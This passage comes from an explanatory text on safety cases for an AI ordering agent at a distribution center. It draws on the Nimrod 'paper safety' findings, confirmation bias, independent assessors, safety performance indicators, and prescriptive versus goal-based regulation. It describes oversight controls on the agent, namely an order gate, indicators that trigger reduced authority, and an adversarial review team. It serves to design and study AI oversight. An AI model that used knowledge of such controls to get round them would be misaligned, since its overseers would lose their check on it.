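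They also leave out how much damage each false claim would do. In the earlier stress test, late deliveries during an epidemic raised stock-outs to about four days a year, so the center would gain more from a second supplier, or from better evidence about deliveries in a crisis, than from another thousand simulated years of the agent's orders.

### The Nimrod and paper safety

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in midair, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the aircraft over the previous few years. In the *Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a hot pipe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the accident.

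Haddon-Cave found that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified and did not make this clear to its customer, and the review called the result "paper safety".

Leveson, who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, has argued that this danger is built into the method. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, a form of *confirmation bias*. At the center, the people writing the safety case might cite 300 simulated years without a broken limit and never ask whether the simulator can produce an epidemic. She recommends looking for ways the system could be unsafe, as in STPA.

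Supporters of safety cases have three main replies. One is that authors should have to record defeaters, so that readers can see which doubts remain. This helps only if somebody has a reason to look for defeaters. The center could ask a second team to argue that the agent is unsafe, and judge that team by the flaws it finds.

Another safeguard is to bring in independent assessors. The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for the independence of the people who verify, audit and assess a system. Formal independence is not enough, because assessors also need time, expertise and the power to refuse approval. Haddon-Cave criticized QinetiQ, the outside adviser on the Nimrod project, for endorsing the work without checking it properly.

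Continuing to test the claims after release seems to be the hardest reply to evade. UL 4600 calls for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. If one order on the supplier's list is missing from the gate's log, the claim that every order goes through the gate is false, even if that order did no harm. For the claim about records, the center could set the limit at two blind counts in a month that differ from the record by more than 10 units. When an indicator crosses its limit, the center has to repair the system or withdraw the claim, and reduce the agent's authority in the meantime.

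Indicators work best for frequent events. An indicator that counted only fires would have been reassuring during the Nimrod's long service without such a fire, whereas one that tracked fuel leaks would have given people something to investigate.

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases." He wanted them to be short, easy to understand and, as far as possible, prepared by the people who operate the equipment. The center's case could follow this advice and fit on a few pages, with the proofs and test results stored separately.

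### Fixed rules or a reasoned case

Prescriptive rules specify what an operator must do or what test a system must pass. They are easier to check and treat competitors alike, and a company cannot avoid them by arguing persuasively. They also preserve lessons from earlier accidents, which helps small operators that could not work them out alone. A warehouse with no safety engineers can comply with a limit on stacking height, but it may struggle to write a convincing safety case.

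The weakness of standards is that someone has to know the right rule in advance. The aviation committee has worked for seven years on guidance for a narrow group of learned models, while AI companies release new models every few months. Software can also meet every requirement and still contribute to an accident if the requirements are wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby count the Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control system among accidents caused by how parts interact.

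A goal-based rule states the required result and leaves the developer to show how the system achieves it. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the draft UN driving rules as goal-based because they rely on a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. Such a rule can admit a new technology immediately and requires the developer to explain the dangers of its own design. But the developer chooses much of the evidence, and a regulator with too few experts may be unable to challenge it. Two regulators may also reach different conclusions from the same safety case, which matters when approval in one country opens the market in others.

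Neither side has controlled experiments showing which approach prevents more accidents. For an agent, the better choice probably depends on how well people understand the hazard. Everyone at the center knows what happens when the store overflows, so a fixed limit is simpler and safer than an argument about each order. But a language model might respond to a strange delivery notice in ways that nobody has foreseen, so the center needs a safety case that explains why a bad response would do little harm.

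In practice, regulators mix the two. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN rules rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, but still require every vehicle to record data. Regulators can also add fixed requirements as they gain experience. In October 2026, the European Commission proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Ten months earlier, the San Francisco blackout had shown why an operator might need one.
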